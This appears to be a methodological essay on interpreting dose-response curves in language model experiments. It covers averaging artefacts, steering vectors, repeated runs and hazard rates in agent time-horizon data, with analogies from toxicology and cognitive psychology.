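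One proposed explanation for why models initially do worse on hard questions is that they learn a misleading shortcut. For example, they might ignore the negation in a question that asks which way heat "doesn't flow". On this question, smaller models gave the right answer an average probability of 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing. They gave 29% to the answer that would be right without the negation, which fits the explanation, but they also gave 29% to another wrong answer. This example is therefore weak evidence that ignoring the negation was the problem.

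The sorting method is a more serious problem. Wu and Lo rated each question's difficulty by the average score of all models below the threshold, and then plotted the scores of those same models. This can produce opposite trends on easy and hard questions even if the models are only guessing. Suppose two models guess on questions with two choices. On each question, the smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 40% or 60% at random, and the larger one gives it 20% or 80%. The larger model's probabilities vary more, so they determine how the questions are sorted, and the "easy" half contains exactly those questions on which it gave the right answer 80%. Performance on easy questions then appears to rise from 50% to 80% with model size, while performance on hard ones falls from 50% to 20%, even though the overall average stays at 50%.

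This example explains only the early divergence. To explain the later fall on easy questions in the same way, we would need a further assumption, such as that the largest models below the threshold guess differently from the others. Wu and Lo also used the two trends to forecast the rise beyond the threshold, but they chose the form of their fitted curves after seeing the shapes. A better test would use half of the models to rate the questions and plot the performance of the other half.

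Steering experiments raise a similar problem, because a vector that works on average may have the opposite effect on some prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that Tan and colleagues, among others, found inconsistent, negligible or even counterproductive effects on individual samples. Braun studied steering on 36 sets of questions with two possible answers and found it more reliable when the activation differences used to build the vector pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the target behaviour were well separated along the vector.

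Reversed items can also change the shape of the aggregate curve. Suppose each unit of steering strength adds 2 logits to the target answer's margin on 75% of prompts and subtracts 2 logits on the other 25%. The average margin rises by 1 logit per unit, so steering appears to work. But at high strengths the model gives the target answer on nearly all of the first group and almost none of the second, so the aggregate rate levels off near 75%. A researcher who saw only this plateau might conclude that the mechanism had saturated, when steering was moving a quarter of the prompts away from the target.

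Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, reports both average and item-level trends in 45 very small models trained on speech addressed to children. He gave them prompts such as "there is a cup and a book. that is a cup. this is a", and varied how many times the prompt named the cup, from zero to three. He measured the log-probability of the named noun minus that of the other noun. He tested three model sizes and three lengths of training, with five noun pairs and five training seeds in each of the nine combinations.

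The average slope was positive in every combination. In the smallest models with the least training, all 25 combinations of noun pair and seed rose at every step, but only 12 did in the largest models with the most training, which were also the best at predicting new text. The average slope in these largest models was steeper, at 1.07 natural-log units per repetition against 0.58, so it did not reveal the irregular items. If the four values had come in random order, about one combination in 25 would have risen at every step, so even the best models had a real upward tendency.

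Cacioli read the probabilities directly, so these irregularities are not sampling noise, but they may still depend on the particular prompts or training seeds. The 25 combinations use only five noun pairs, so they are not 25 independent items. His curves for the longest-trained models also flatten as repetitions accumulate, and a prompt-specific effect could more easily reverse the smaller later increases.

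Steering can also change the order of the items. In *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, Cho (2026) studied 121 pairs of weak and strong words, such as "some" and "all". People who hear "some pets" usually infer "not all pets", but those who hear "warm" rarely infer "not hot". Cho added a steering vector to activations from four models and checked whether the result was closer to the activations for the "not all" sentence or the "all" sentence.

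Steering every item with the same strength made the first outcome much more common, but an item's rate before steering was almost unrelated to its rate afterwards (rank correlations between −0.02 and 0.05). When Cho used stronger steering for pairs that people interpret more strongly, the correlations rose to between 0.27 and 0.39. She concludes that the models' activations encode these graded differences and that graded steering recovers them.

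The second result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the experimenter supplied the grades by choosing the strengths. The first result also has a simpler explanation. The inference was rare before steering, and uniform steering raised most items by a similarly large amount. If many items start near 0% and end near 100%, small differences at the two extremes determine their order, and the correlation can vanish even if the items have very different thresholds. Measuring each item's curve at several weaker uniform strengths would show whether the items cross over in the same order as before. Cho also compared activations rather than the models' answers, so the study does not show that steering erased the differences in what the models would write.

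### Averages within an item

An item curve may itself be an average. Suppose a question has five wordings, and the answer changes abruptly at dose 3 for the first, 4 for the second, and so on up to 7. An experimenter who picks a wording at random for each run will record a gradual rise, even though each wording has a sharp threshold. Plotting each wording separately would reveal the steps. Random sampling of tokens adds another average, and examining it requires repeated runs of exactly the same prompt. Scores for long answers also average over tokens, some of which may respond abruptly and others gradually.

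Several mechanisms remain possible even when the probability for a single wording is measured precisely. Showing that individual items respond gradually would rule out a population of sharp switches, but it would not distinguish a steady push on the log-odds from a component that saturates gradually.

Researchers also need to choose items without looking at the responses they plan to plot. Suppose the dose has no effect on any of 1,000 items, and the model gives the target answer to each item half the time. If a researcher runs every item ten times at a low dose and ten times at a high one, then keeps the 100 items with the largest increases, their average rise will be about 39 percentage points by chance alone, and their curves will make them look unusually sensitive to the dose. New runs of the same 100 items would show an average rise near zero, so the researcher should use one set of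 runs to select items and another to plot their curves.

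## Repeated runs of the same item

An item whose answer changes at dose 5 on one run may change there on every run or only on some. Toxicologists face a harder version of this problem because they cannot retest a dead animal. A single round of deaths could result either from fixed individual tolerances or from pure chance acting equally on every animal, the two accounts described earlier.

The two accounts predict different results from a second exposure. Newman and McCloskey (2000), in *The Individual Tolerance Concept Is Not the Sole Explanation*, imagine animals living below a source that repeatedly releases enough poison to kill half of them, with time to recover in between. If tolerances are fixed, the first release kills every animal whose tolerance is below that dose, and later releases kill almost none. If death is random, each release kills half of the remaining animals, leaving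 50%, then 25%, then 12.5% of the original population.

### Fixed tolerance and chance in animals

Newman and McCloskey first put the same 40 zebrafish into a solution of benzocaine, an anaesthetic, five times at weekly intervals, and recorded how long each fish took to lose consciousness. If tolerance is fixed, the same fish should lose consciousness first every time. After adjusting for body weight and for small differences between trials, they found a variance in log time of 0.220 between fish and a residual variance of 0.084. Lasting differences between fish therefore accounted for about 72% of the remaining variation. The other 28% includes chance, measurement error and any changes in a fish's condition from week to week.

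Their experiments with lethal doses did not support fixed tolerance. They exposed 360 mosquitofish to a lethal concentration of salt and 160 to a harmless one. In the lethal group 56% died, and in the other group none did. After at least four weeks of recovery, they exposed survivors from both groups to a lethal concentration. If tolerance were fixed, the first exposure would have removed the most sensitive fish from the lethal group, so its survivors should have died much more slowly at first. But the two groups died at similar rates, with no statistically significant difference. In the experiment with pentachlorophenol, a pesticide, the first exposure killed 42% of the lethal group, and the second again showed no significant difference between the groups.

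The salt result has another possible explanation. Most of the deaths from the first exposure came after it had ended, some of them weeks later, so the survivors may have been both more tolerant and weaker. This is less plausible for pentachlorophenol, because those deaths stopped within eight hours after the exposure ended. The second exposures also lasted much longer than the first (104 hours against 24 for pentachlorophenol), so we would expect many deaths eventually even if tolerances were fixed, and only the early part of the second exposure is a clear test.

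Zhao and Newman (2007), in *The Theory Underlying Dose–Response Models Influences Predictions for Intermittent Exposures*, examined the early part of the second exposure separately in amphipods (small crustaceans). Survivors of a pentachlorophenol exposure that had killed about half of their group died more slowly for the first 14 to 16 hours of the second exposure, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.03 and 0.06 in two experiments). But 25% to 30% of them still died in that period, whereas fixed tolerance predicts almost no deaths. With copper, the survivors died about as fast as animals that had never been exposed to it.

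Vu and Klaine (2014), in *Testing the individual effective dose hypothesis*, gave water fleas four one-day exposures to copper, each at the dose expected to kill half the animals at that age. They found that chance explained survival well. Water fleas in such tests are often clones, so it isn't surprising that they showed few lasting differences. The balance between tolerance and chance seems to depend on the poison and the species, so researchers need to measure it in each case.

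Language models are easier to retest than fish because a run doesn't damage the model, and the model doesn't learn from one run to the next. An experimenter can run the same prompt hundreds of times from the same starting state.

### What a second run adds

The three populations with μ = 5 have the same aggregate curve but combine threshold differences and run-to-run noise in different proportions. At dose 5, half of all runs in each population give a changed answer, but the populations differ in how often two runs of the same item both do.

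Suppose the model changes its answer to item i with probability p_i on each run, and the runs are independent. The answer then changes on both runs with probability p_i², and the rate over the test set is the average of p_i². If the thresholds are fixed and there is no noise, p_i is 1 for half of the items and 0 for the rest, so the average is 50%. If noise is the only source of variation, p_i is 0.5 for every item, so the average is 25%.

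The mixed population takes another step. An item with threshold θ_i changes on the first run if θ_i − ε₁ is below the dose, and on the second if θ_i − ε₂ is below it, where ε₁ and ε₂ are separate draws of noise. Both quantities contain the same θ_i, so they are normal variables with correlation

ρ = s_b² / (s_b² + s_w²) = 1.6² / (1.6² + 1.2²) = 0.64

Dose 5 is the mean of both. Two normal variables with correlation ρ both fall below their means with probability

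1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π) = 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36

The formula also gives 50% for ρ = 1 and 25% for ρ = 0, which matches the other two populations. Similar calculations give the rates at other doses:

| | Dose 3 | Dose 5 | Dose 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run changes, in all three populations | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Both runs change, fixed thresholds | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Both runs change, mixed population | 8% | 36% | 76% |
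| Both runs change, noise only | 3% | 25% | 71% |

A researcher can also use the formula in reverse. If both runs change in 36% of cases at dose 5, ρ must be about 0.64. The aggregate curve gives s_b² + s_w² = 4, so s_b is about 1.6 and s_w is about 1.2.

This calculation relies on normal distributions, but part of the result does not. The variance of p_i across items is the average of p_i² minus the square of the average of p_i, which is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11 in the mixed population. Two independent runs per item are enough to estimate this variance for any distribution of p_i, but they don't determine the rest of the distribution, for the reason Singh and Singh gave for repeated attempts at mathematics problems.

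The rate at which both runs succeed means little without the rate for single runs. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), a test in which agents rebuild circuits from experiments on their pins, GPT-6 Astra passed 5 of the 18 tasks (27.8%) in both of two runs. An agent that always passed those five tasks and always failed the others would get this result. An agent with a 53% chance of passing each task in each run would also get it, on average. The single-run rate would be about 28% for the first agent and 53% for the second.

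Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. They calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in right and wrong results that comes from differences between questions. On the hardest questions, it was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5, both with web search. They conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more accurate.

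Part of this difference may come from accuracy alone, because GPT-4o answered only 6.6% of these questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 44.2%. In the mixed population above, the correlation between two runs' results (changed or unchanged) is 0.44 at the dose where half of the runs change but 0.33 at the dose where 6.6% do, even though the thresholds and noise are the same at both doses. This effect is too small to explain the whole gap between the two agents, but the comparison rests on only 26 questions.

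### Hazards and time-horizon curves

Researchers have drawn conclusions about how AI agents fail from the curves behind METR's 50% time horizon, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced. METR's logistic fit in log time can be written as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness.

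Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simpler constant-hazard curve, S(t) = e^(−λt), with t again in human time. Under this curve, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, and the 80% horizon should be 32% as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He suggested that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any step means failing the task, and that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes.

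By February 2026 he had changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, relied on another researcher's fits of the Weibull curve to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. The fitted κ was about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for humans, and every model's value was significantly below 1. Ord concluded that the longer an agent has kept going, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

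But the curve averages over tasks, and Ord warned in a footnote to his 2025 paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can look like a declining hazard. The formula is the same as for the forgetting curves. If the rates are gamma-distributed with a = 1, the exponential curves average to 1/(1 + t/b), which is METR's curve with β = 1 and h = b.

With β = 1, the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost the same. That model's two horizons therefore fit a constant hazard on every task at least as well as they fit a falling one, if the tasks differ in difficulty in the right way.

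Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out what such a curve can establish. (This is a different Zhao from the one who studied amphipods.) The paper is a single-author preprint from November 2026. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, and Zhao reports checking the proofs and results personally. In the model, the agent completes task i with probability

p_i = exp(−Z_i·(t/s)^k)

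where Z_i describes how hard the task is for its length, and k is the shape of the hazard within a task. The hazard falls within a task if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The difficulties Z_i may have any distribution, provided it is the same for short and long tasks.

Zhao proves that METR's curve with slope β can come from tasks with shape k if and only if k is at least β. With u = (t/s)^k, the average of exp(−Z_i·u) over tasks must equal 1/(1 + c·u^(β/k)) for some constant c. When u is small, the average falls from 1 in proportion to u, at a rate equal to the mean of Z_i. If k is smaller than β, the required curve starts flat, so the mean of Z_i must be zero. Since Z_i cannot be negative, no task could ever fail, which contradicts the curve. If k is at least β, a known distribution of difficulties gives the required curve exactly.

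The curve therefore sets only a lower bound on k. With β = 0.8, the hazard within each task could fall slightly, stay constant or rise steeply. The same bound applies to Weibull fits, so a fitted κ of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard but different difficulties, a Weibull fit to single runs gave κ = 0.53.

### The shift between one run and two

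Repeated runs can narrow the range if the model is right and the runs of a task are independent. Two runs of task i both succeed with probability

p_i² = exp(−2Z_i·(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z_i·(2^(1/k)·t/s)^k)

The last expression is the chance that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging over tasks gives Zhao's shift rule, in which S₂(t) is the chance that both runs succeed:

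S₂(t) = S(2^(1/k)·t)

With a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the multiplier is 2. Three kinds of task can share the curve with β = 0.8 and still differ in their two-run results at the 50% horizon:

| Shape k | Hazard within a task | Length multiplier | One run succeeds | Both runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls | 2.38 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
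| 1 | Constant | 2 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 2 | Rises | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The last column follows from substituting the shifted length into S(t), which gives 1/(1 + 2^(0.8/k)).

More agreement between runs means a larger k, for the same reason as in the threshold populations. If success on each task falls steeply with length but the average falls gradually, the tasks must differ widely in difficulty. Most tasks are then either easy or very hard for the agent, so two runs usually give the same result.

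The direction of the test does not depend on the Weibull form. If the average hazard from the start of a task up to time t never increases with t, doubling the length at most doubles the total risk, so the multiplier must be at least 2. As long as the other assumptions hold, a multiplier reliably below 2 is evidence against both constant and steadily falling hazards, but it doesn't show that the hazard rises at every point in the task.

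### What METR's repeated runs contain

METR ran its agents several times on many tasks, and the runs agree more often than task length alone would predict. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Of the sets of runs by one model on one task, 83% were unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures. If all runs were independent and a model's chance of success depended only on the task's length, about 60% would be unanimous. Even that figure is high because models nearly always pass the shortest tasks and fail the longest.

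This is strong evidence against the joint assumption that all tasks of the same length have the same success rate and that runs are independent. It does not show whether the extra agreement comes from lasting differences between tasks or from correlation between runs. Nguyen and Fithian gave each task its own difficulty and added a correlation between runs of the same model on the same task, because a model may be unusually good or bad at a particular task. In their statistical model, many runs of one task provide less information than the same number of runs spread over different tasks.

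Zhao uses the same agreement to estimate k from two public releases of METR's data. The earlier release has 170 tasks and the later one 228, but they share 155 tasks and some runs, so they are not independent replications. For each AI model, Zhao fitted the logistic curve to the success rates, estimated how far the two-run curve was shifted from it, and resampled whole families of similar tasks to calculate 95% intervals. Zhao reports the results as 1/k, which is above 1 when the hazard falls and below 1 when it rises.

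No model's interval lay entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses, so the repeated runs provide no evidence that hazards fall within tasks. However, many intervals included 1 and so did not rule out a falling hazard.

The evidence for rising hazards comes from models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes. The table gives Zhao's estimates for these models from pairs of runs in different batches. A batch is a group of runs that METR started at about the same time. A dash means there is no such estimate.

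| Model | Estimate of 1/k, earlier release | Estimate of 1/k, later release |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.76) | – |
| o3 | 0.39 (0.17 to 0.76) | 0.46 (0.21 to 0.88) |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.54) | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.82) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 (0.16 to 0.79) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.61) | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 0.67 (0.37 to 1.19) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.97) |
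| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.05) |

All five intervals in the earlier release lie below 1, as do three of the five in the later one. For GPT-5, an estimate of 0.30 means that two runs both succeed about as often as a single run succeeds on tasks 23% longer. Under a constant hazard, those tasks would have to be twice as long.

These results depend on several assumptions that the data cannot verify:

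- Runs of the same task in different batches are independent.
- Long tasks are no harder for their length than short ones, and the mix of task types does not change with length in a way that distorts the shift.
- The logistic curve in log time is correct.
- METR's decisions about which tasks to run again and which runs to exclude did not depend on the results.

Zhao also calculated each interval separately, without allowing for the number of models and analyses.

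The logistic assumption is doubtful for tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that these tasks are about equally difficult for AI models, so the true success curve has a flat stretch that a logistic curve doesn't capture. This affected their estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and may matter less for the stronger models in the table.

Estimates from the later release also vary with how METR obtained the human times. METR had no usable timings from people for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. When Zhao used all pairs of runs and all tasks, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below 1. When Zhao used only the tasks with timings from people, none did. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also changed. Across all models that Zhao could analyse, the median was 0.66 for all tasks, 0.78 for the timed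 tasks and 0.98 for the tasks with estimated times. Both subsets gave a higher median than the full set, so combining two unlike groups of tasks may have lowered the overall estimate. However, the sets of models differed, and Zhao could not establish the cause.

### What can break the inference

Correlation between runs is the most obvious danger. If a server fault makes every run in a batch fail, the runs agree for a reason unrelated to the task. Zhao calculates that if the true 1/k is 0.5, a correlation of 0.1 between runs would lower the estimate to 0.37, making the hazard appear to rise more than it does. Comparing runs from different batches removes the effect of a fault confined to one batch, but not the effect of one that recurs across batches.

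Zhao tried to measure the extra correlation by comparing pairs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. For the five strongest models in the earlier release, the estimate was 0.17, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.82. This interval is too wide to show that estimates from same-batch pairs are reliable, so the different-batch results in the table are stronger evidence. A remaining correlation of 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the model, would be enough to raise these models' estimates of 1/k to 1.

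Near-deterministic decoding causes a similar problem. If a model always outputs its most probable answer (arg-max decoding), and it gives the right answer 51% probability and the wrong one 49%, it will succeed on every run, although ordinary sampling would fail almost half the time. If all the items are this consistent across runs, the two-run curve coincides with the single-run curve, and the estimated k is infinite. Using different batches does not help if every batch has the same decoding setting.

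If an experimenter adds random noise to a model's activations but uses the same random seed for every run, each item receives identical noise each time, and variation that should count as chance will look like a fixed threshold. If the noise stays the same but the system samples tokens at random, the repeated runs measure only the variation from sampling. The experimenter therefore has to decide which sources of variation count as chance and redraw each of them on every run.

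Selective re-running can distort the estimate even if every run is independent. If a researcher repeats only failed runs, no repeated item can have two successes, however reliable the model is. Less extreme selection also distorted the estimate in Zhao's calculations, where the true 1/k was 1. Including each task with a probability equal to its chance of failure raised the estimate to 1.14, and including it with a probability equal to its chance of success raised it to 1.73. Leaving out tasks that every model or no model solves raised it to 1.69. It is safer to fix the number of runs for every item before seeing any results and to report every run.

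Even with perfect repeated runs, METR's data would still not include the same task at several lengths. To interpret k as a change in hazard during a task, we have to assume that an eight-hour task resembles a one-hour task that continues for seven more hours. But the short task might be fixing a small bug and the long one training a classifier. An estimate of k above 1 could mean that mistakes compound as an agent works, or that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a human needs. Zhao points out that the data fit both readings.

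A large k may reflect which skills an agent has rather than a process that unfolds over time. If an agent lacks a skill that a task requires, it will fail on every run, and if it has all the necessary skills, it may succeed on nearly every run. Repeated runs would then agree closely and k would be large, even if the risk of failure never changed as the agent worked. The finding that 83% of sets were unanimous fits this explanation as well as it fits compounding mistakes.

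Zhao proposes running an agent repeatedly on shortened versions of the same task, where each version is the opening part of the next longer one. If the agent passes a two-hour version 80% of the time and the four-hour version 40% of the time, then 20% of runs fail in the first two hours and half of the rest fail in the next two, so the hazard has risen.

A falling hazard would be harder to interpret, even within one task. Some runs may begin with a poor plan and fail early, while runs with a good plan continue at a constant low risk. The average risk among surviving runs would then fall, as it does in a mixture of easy and hard tasks. To test for this, an experimenter could save the agent's state and files partway through several successful runs and continue from each saved state many times. If continuations from some saved states fail much more often than those from others, the runs already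 differed at that point, and the loss of weaker runs could partly explain a falling average hazard.

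## Varying two inputs at once

Repeated runs can separate chance from lasting differences between items, but they don't show how an input acts inside the model. Changing a second input can help, because mechanisms that agree on the curve for each input alone may disagree about the two together. (The second change can also be in how the experimenter delivers the dose, as when Kaplanski compared overwriting a loop's output with showing the model the text once.)

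Suppose a model gives a certain answer on 2% of runs, and that adding either ten examples to the prompt or a steering vector raises this to 12%. If each input adds 2 to the log-odds, starting from −4, the two together will give 50%. If they act through separate routes, either of which can independently produce the answer, they will give about 21%. If only the stronger input counts, they will give 12%. Testing the two inputs together can therefore distinguish mechanisms that give the same results when each input is tested alone.

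### Serial and parallel search

Psychologists developed this approach to study memory. A person memorises a short list, sees an item and says whether it was on the list. In 1966, Sternberg found that response times rose almost linearly with the length of the list (Townsend, 1990, *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*). He concluded that people check the items one at a time, which is called serial search. Many researchers assumed that a parallel search, which checks all the items at once, would take the same time however long the list was.

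That assumption fails if the items share a limited capacity. Suppose one item takes 40 milliseconds of a person's full capacity. A serial search of n items takes 40n milliseconds. A parallel search that gives each item an equal share also takes 40n milliseconds, because each item is processed at 1/n of full speed. Both searches therefore predict the same line. As Townsend points out, a rising line primarily shows that capacity is limited. A flat line can be much stronger evidence for parallel search.

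A factorial design tests every combination of two or more manipulations. Here the experimenter could use two items and make each one easy or hard to check, which gives four conditions. The mean interaction contrast summarises their mean response times:

C = T(hard, hard) − T(hard, easy) − T(easy, hard) + T(easy, easy)

If making one item harder adds the same time whatever the other item is like, C is zero. Let an easy item need 40 milliseconds of full capacity and a hard one 60:

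| Type of search | Both easy | One hard | Both hard | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 80 | 100 | 120 | 0 |
| Parallel, each item keeps half the capacity | 80 | 120 | 120 | −40 |
| The same, but the first item to finish triggers the response | 80 | 80 | 120 | +40 |
| Parallel, a finished item passes its capacity to the other | 80 | 100 | 120 | 0 |

The first three rows illustrate general results that Townsend describes. Serial search gives a contrast of zero. Independent parallel processes give a negative contrast if all of them must finish, and a positive one if the first to finish is enough.

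The last row is a parallel search that still looks serial. Its two processes are not independent, because a hard item finishes after 100 milliseconds beside an easy item but after 120 beside another hard one. *Double jeopardy in inferring cognitive processes* (Fific, 2014) lists independence among the assumptions of the test, along with selective influence, which means that each manipulation affects only its own process. *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models* (Townsend, Yang and Burns, 2011) also stresses that researchers need to consider capacity, dependence and the stopping rule together with the order of processing. A factorial design therefore separates many, but not all, versions of the two theories.

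Averaging can mislead here too. If half the participants search serially and half use the parallel search in the second row, the average contrast is −20, which matches neither group. One person may also switch between the two kinds of search from trial to trial. In *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces*, Cheng and Little (2025) used a factorial design to study how people combine the spacing of the eyes with the height of the lips when they categorise faces. The best-fitting model was a mixture of serial and parallel processing.

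### Additivity depends on the scale

Cheng and Little also consider coactive processing, in which evidence from both features is added into a single total before the decision. Suppose an easy feature contributes 3 units of evidence per millisecond and a hard one contributes 2, and the person responds when the total reaches 1,200. The response takes 200 milliseconds with two easy features, 240 with one easy and one hard, and 300 with two hard. The contrast is +20 even though the contributions add, because response time is inversely proportional to their combined rate. This interaction would disappear if the experimenter analysed 1 divided by the response time.

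Probabilities cause the same problem in language models. If two inputs each add 2 to the log-odds, the table shows what happens from two starting points:

| Starting log-odds | Neither input | One input | Both inputs | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 12% | 50% | +28 points |
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 98% | −28 points |

The contrast is zero in both cases when measured in log-odds, but a researcher who looked only at percentages might report that the inputs reinforce each other in the first case and interfere in the second. An interaction in percentages is therefore weak evidence that two inputs interact inside a model.

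### Examples and steering as evidence and prior

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) varied the number of examples in a prompt and the strength of a steering vector together. They propose that both inputs change a model's belief in a hidden concept.

In their main tasks, the concept is a persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. The model reads a statement and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it would say such a thing. Before the test question, the prompt contains up to 128 other questions with answers that fit the persona. The fitting answer is "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half. The researchers calculated the probability of the fitting answer from the model's logits.

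Let c be the hypothesis that the persona applies, c′ the hypothesis that it does not, and x the examples. In log-odds, Bayes' rule is a sum:

log(p(c|x)/p(c′|x)) = log(p(c)/p(c′)) + log(p(x|c)/p(x|c′))

The first term on the right is the prior, which is the belief before any examples. The second is the evidence from the examples.

If every example carried the same weight, the evidence would grow in proportion to their number, N. Earlier studies had found that models learn from examples with diminishing returns, so Bigelow and colleagues assume that the nth example adds A/n^α, where A and α are constants. Adding up N examples gives approximately

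A·N^(1−α)/(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

where γ is short for A/(1−α).

For steering, they start from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. They assume that a logistic classifier can read the probability of c from the position of an activation along this direction. Moving the activation s units along it then changes the log-odds by a constant amount, as. Because this change does not depend on the examples, they interpret it as a change in the prior. The complete model has four fitted constants, a, b, γ and α:

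log-odds of the fitting answer = b + as + γN^(1−α)

The probability is therefore a logistic sigmoid in steering strength, and also in N^(1−α). It reaches 50% when the log-odds are zero, which happens at

N\* = (−(b + as)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

provided b + as is negative. With the made-up values b = −6, a = 1, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, an unsteered model needs 36 examples to reach 50%. It needs 25 at a steering strength of 1 and 16 at a strength of 2, but 49 at a strength of −1. The savings are unequal in numbers of examples but equal on the √N axis, where each unit of steering moves the curve by one unit.

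Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on the open model Llama-3.1-8B. For each persona, they combined 25 example counts with 29 steering strengths and averaged the probabilities over 100 random sequences of examples. Positive steering shifted the learning curve towards fewer examples, and negative steering towards more.

They then fitted the equation with a few neighbouring steering strengths left out and predicted the behaviour at those strengths. The correlation between the predictions and the model's probabilities averaged 0.98 over the five personas. The other tests gave these correlations:

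| Test | Correlation on held-out data |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, same personas | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B, same personas | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model | 0.98 |
| Traits that the model adopts more readily, such as an interest in science | 0.87 |
| Financial sentiment with switched labels | 0.96 |

In the sentiment task, the model labelled sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the labels in the examples had their meanings switched. The steering vector pointed from the normal labels towards the switched ones. The model needed many more examples than in the persona tasks, but the same equation described the results.

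The shape of any one of these curves is weak evidence for the theory. The researchers chose α to fit the data, and stretching an axis can make many rising curves look like a sigmoid. The curves together are better evidence, because the same stretch must turn the curves for every steering strength into parallel straight lines on a log-odds scale.

This pattern counts against several mechanisms with strong interactions. If steering worked only when the prompt contained examples, it would have no effect at N = 0. If steering and examples could each produce the answer through a separate route, steering would raise the floor of the learning curve without moving the midpoint of the remaining rise. The observed shifts fit better with the effects of steering and examples adding in log-odds.

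The correlation of 0.98 still comes from a lenient test of additivity. Most of the steering strengths were only 0.1 apart, so the researchers were usually predicting results at strengths between nearby ones they had already fitted. Much of the data also lay on long plateaus near 100%, where many equations would fit well. The researchers gave the plateaus less weight when fitting. They also predicted the crossover points N\* separately, which is a more demanding test because it leaves out the plateaus. The correlations for the crossover points were 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma.

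A stricter test would estimate b and a from the steering sweep without examples, and γ and α from the example sweep without steering. The additive equation would then predict every combination with no constants left to adjust. The researcher could also add a term δsN^(1−α). If δ were clearly different from zero, steering would change how effective each example is.

### The same sigmoid without belief

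The sigmoid that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived for steering does not depend on any belief. Their simplified model has no layers or attention. Each context (the text before the next token) has its own vector h, and multiplying h by a matrix gives the logits. They assume each token belongs to exactly one concept and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token has one fixed probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts. They also assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities match those in the data.

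These assumptions are unrealistic, as the researchers acknowledge, but they make the effect of steering easy to calculate. They build the steering vector in the usual way, from contexts with and without the target concept. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z after contexts with the concept minus its average after contexts without it. Steering with strength s then gives

p_s(z) ∝ p_0(z)·e^(sM(z))

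so that tokens with a larger M(z) gain more. The logarithm of a token's probability changes with s at the rate

M(z) − M̄(s)

where M̄(s) is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. As steering shifts probability towards tokens with a high M, this average rises. A token with a middling M therefore gains at first and loses once the average has overtaken it.

Suppose tokens A and B belong to the target concept and C does not, with M equal to 2, 1 and 0:

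| Steering strength | A | B | C | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% | 26% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | Under 1% | Over 99% |

These are the two shapes described earlier, a bump for the single token B and an S for the whole concept. Only tokens with the highest or lowest M keep rising or falling. The S doesn't have to be an exact logistic curve. In this example, the concept's log-odds rise by 1.2 between strengths 0 and 1, but by about 1.8 per unit between strengths 3 and 5. So when a score groups several tokens, its log-odds can curve even if every logit changes linearly. Bigelow and colleagues' "Yes" and "No" questions largely avoid this problem.

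The theory also predicts how steering affects the cross-entropy loss on ordinary text. A perfectly trained model already has the lowest loss it can reach, so steering in either direction makes it worse. For small s, the increase is approximately

½Vs²

where V is the variance of M among the tokens that the model predicts, averaged over contexts. The loss is therefore U-shaped near zero, and doubling a small steering strength roughly quadruples the damage.

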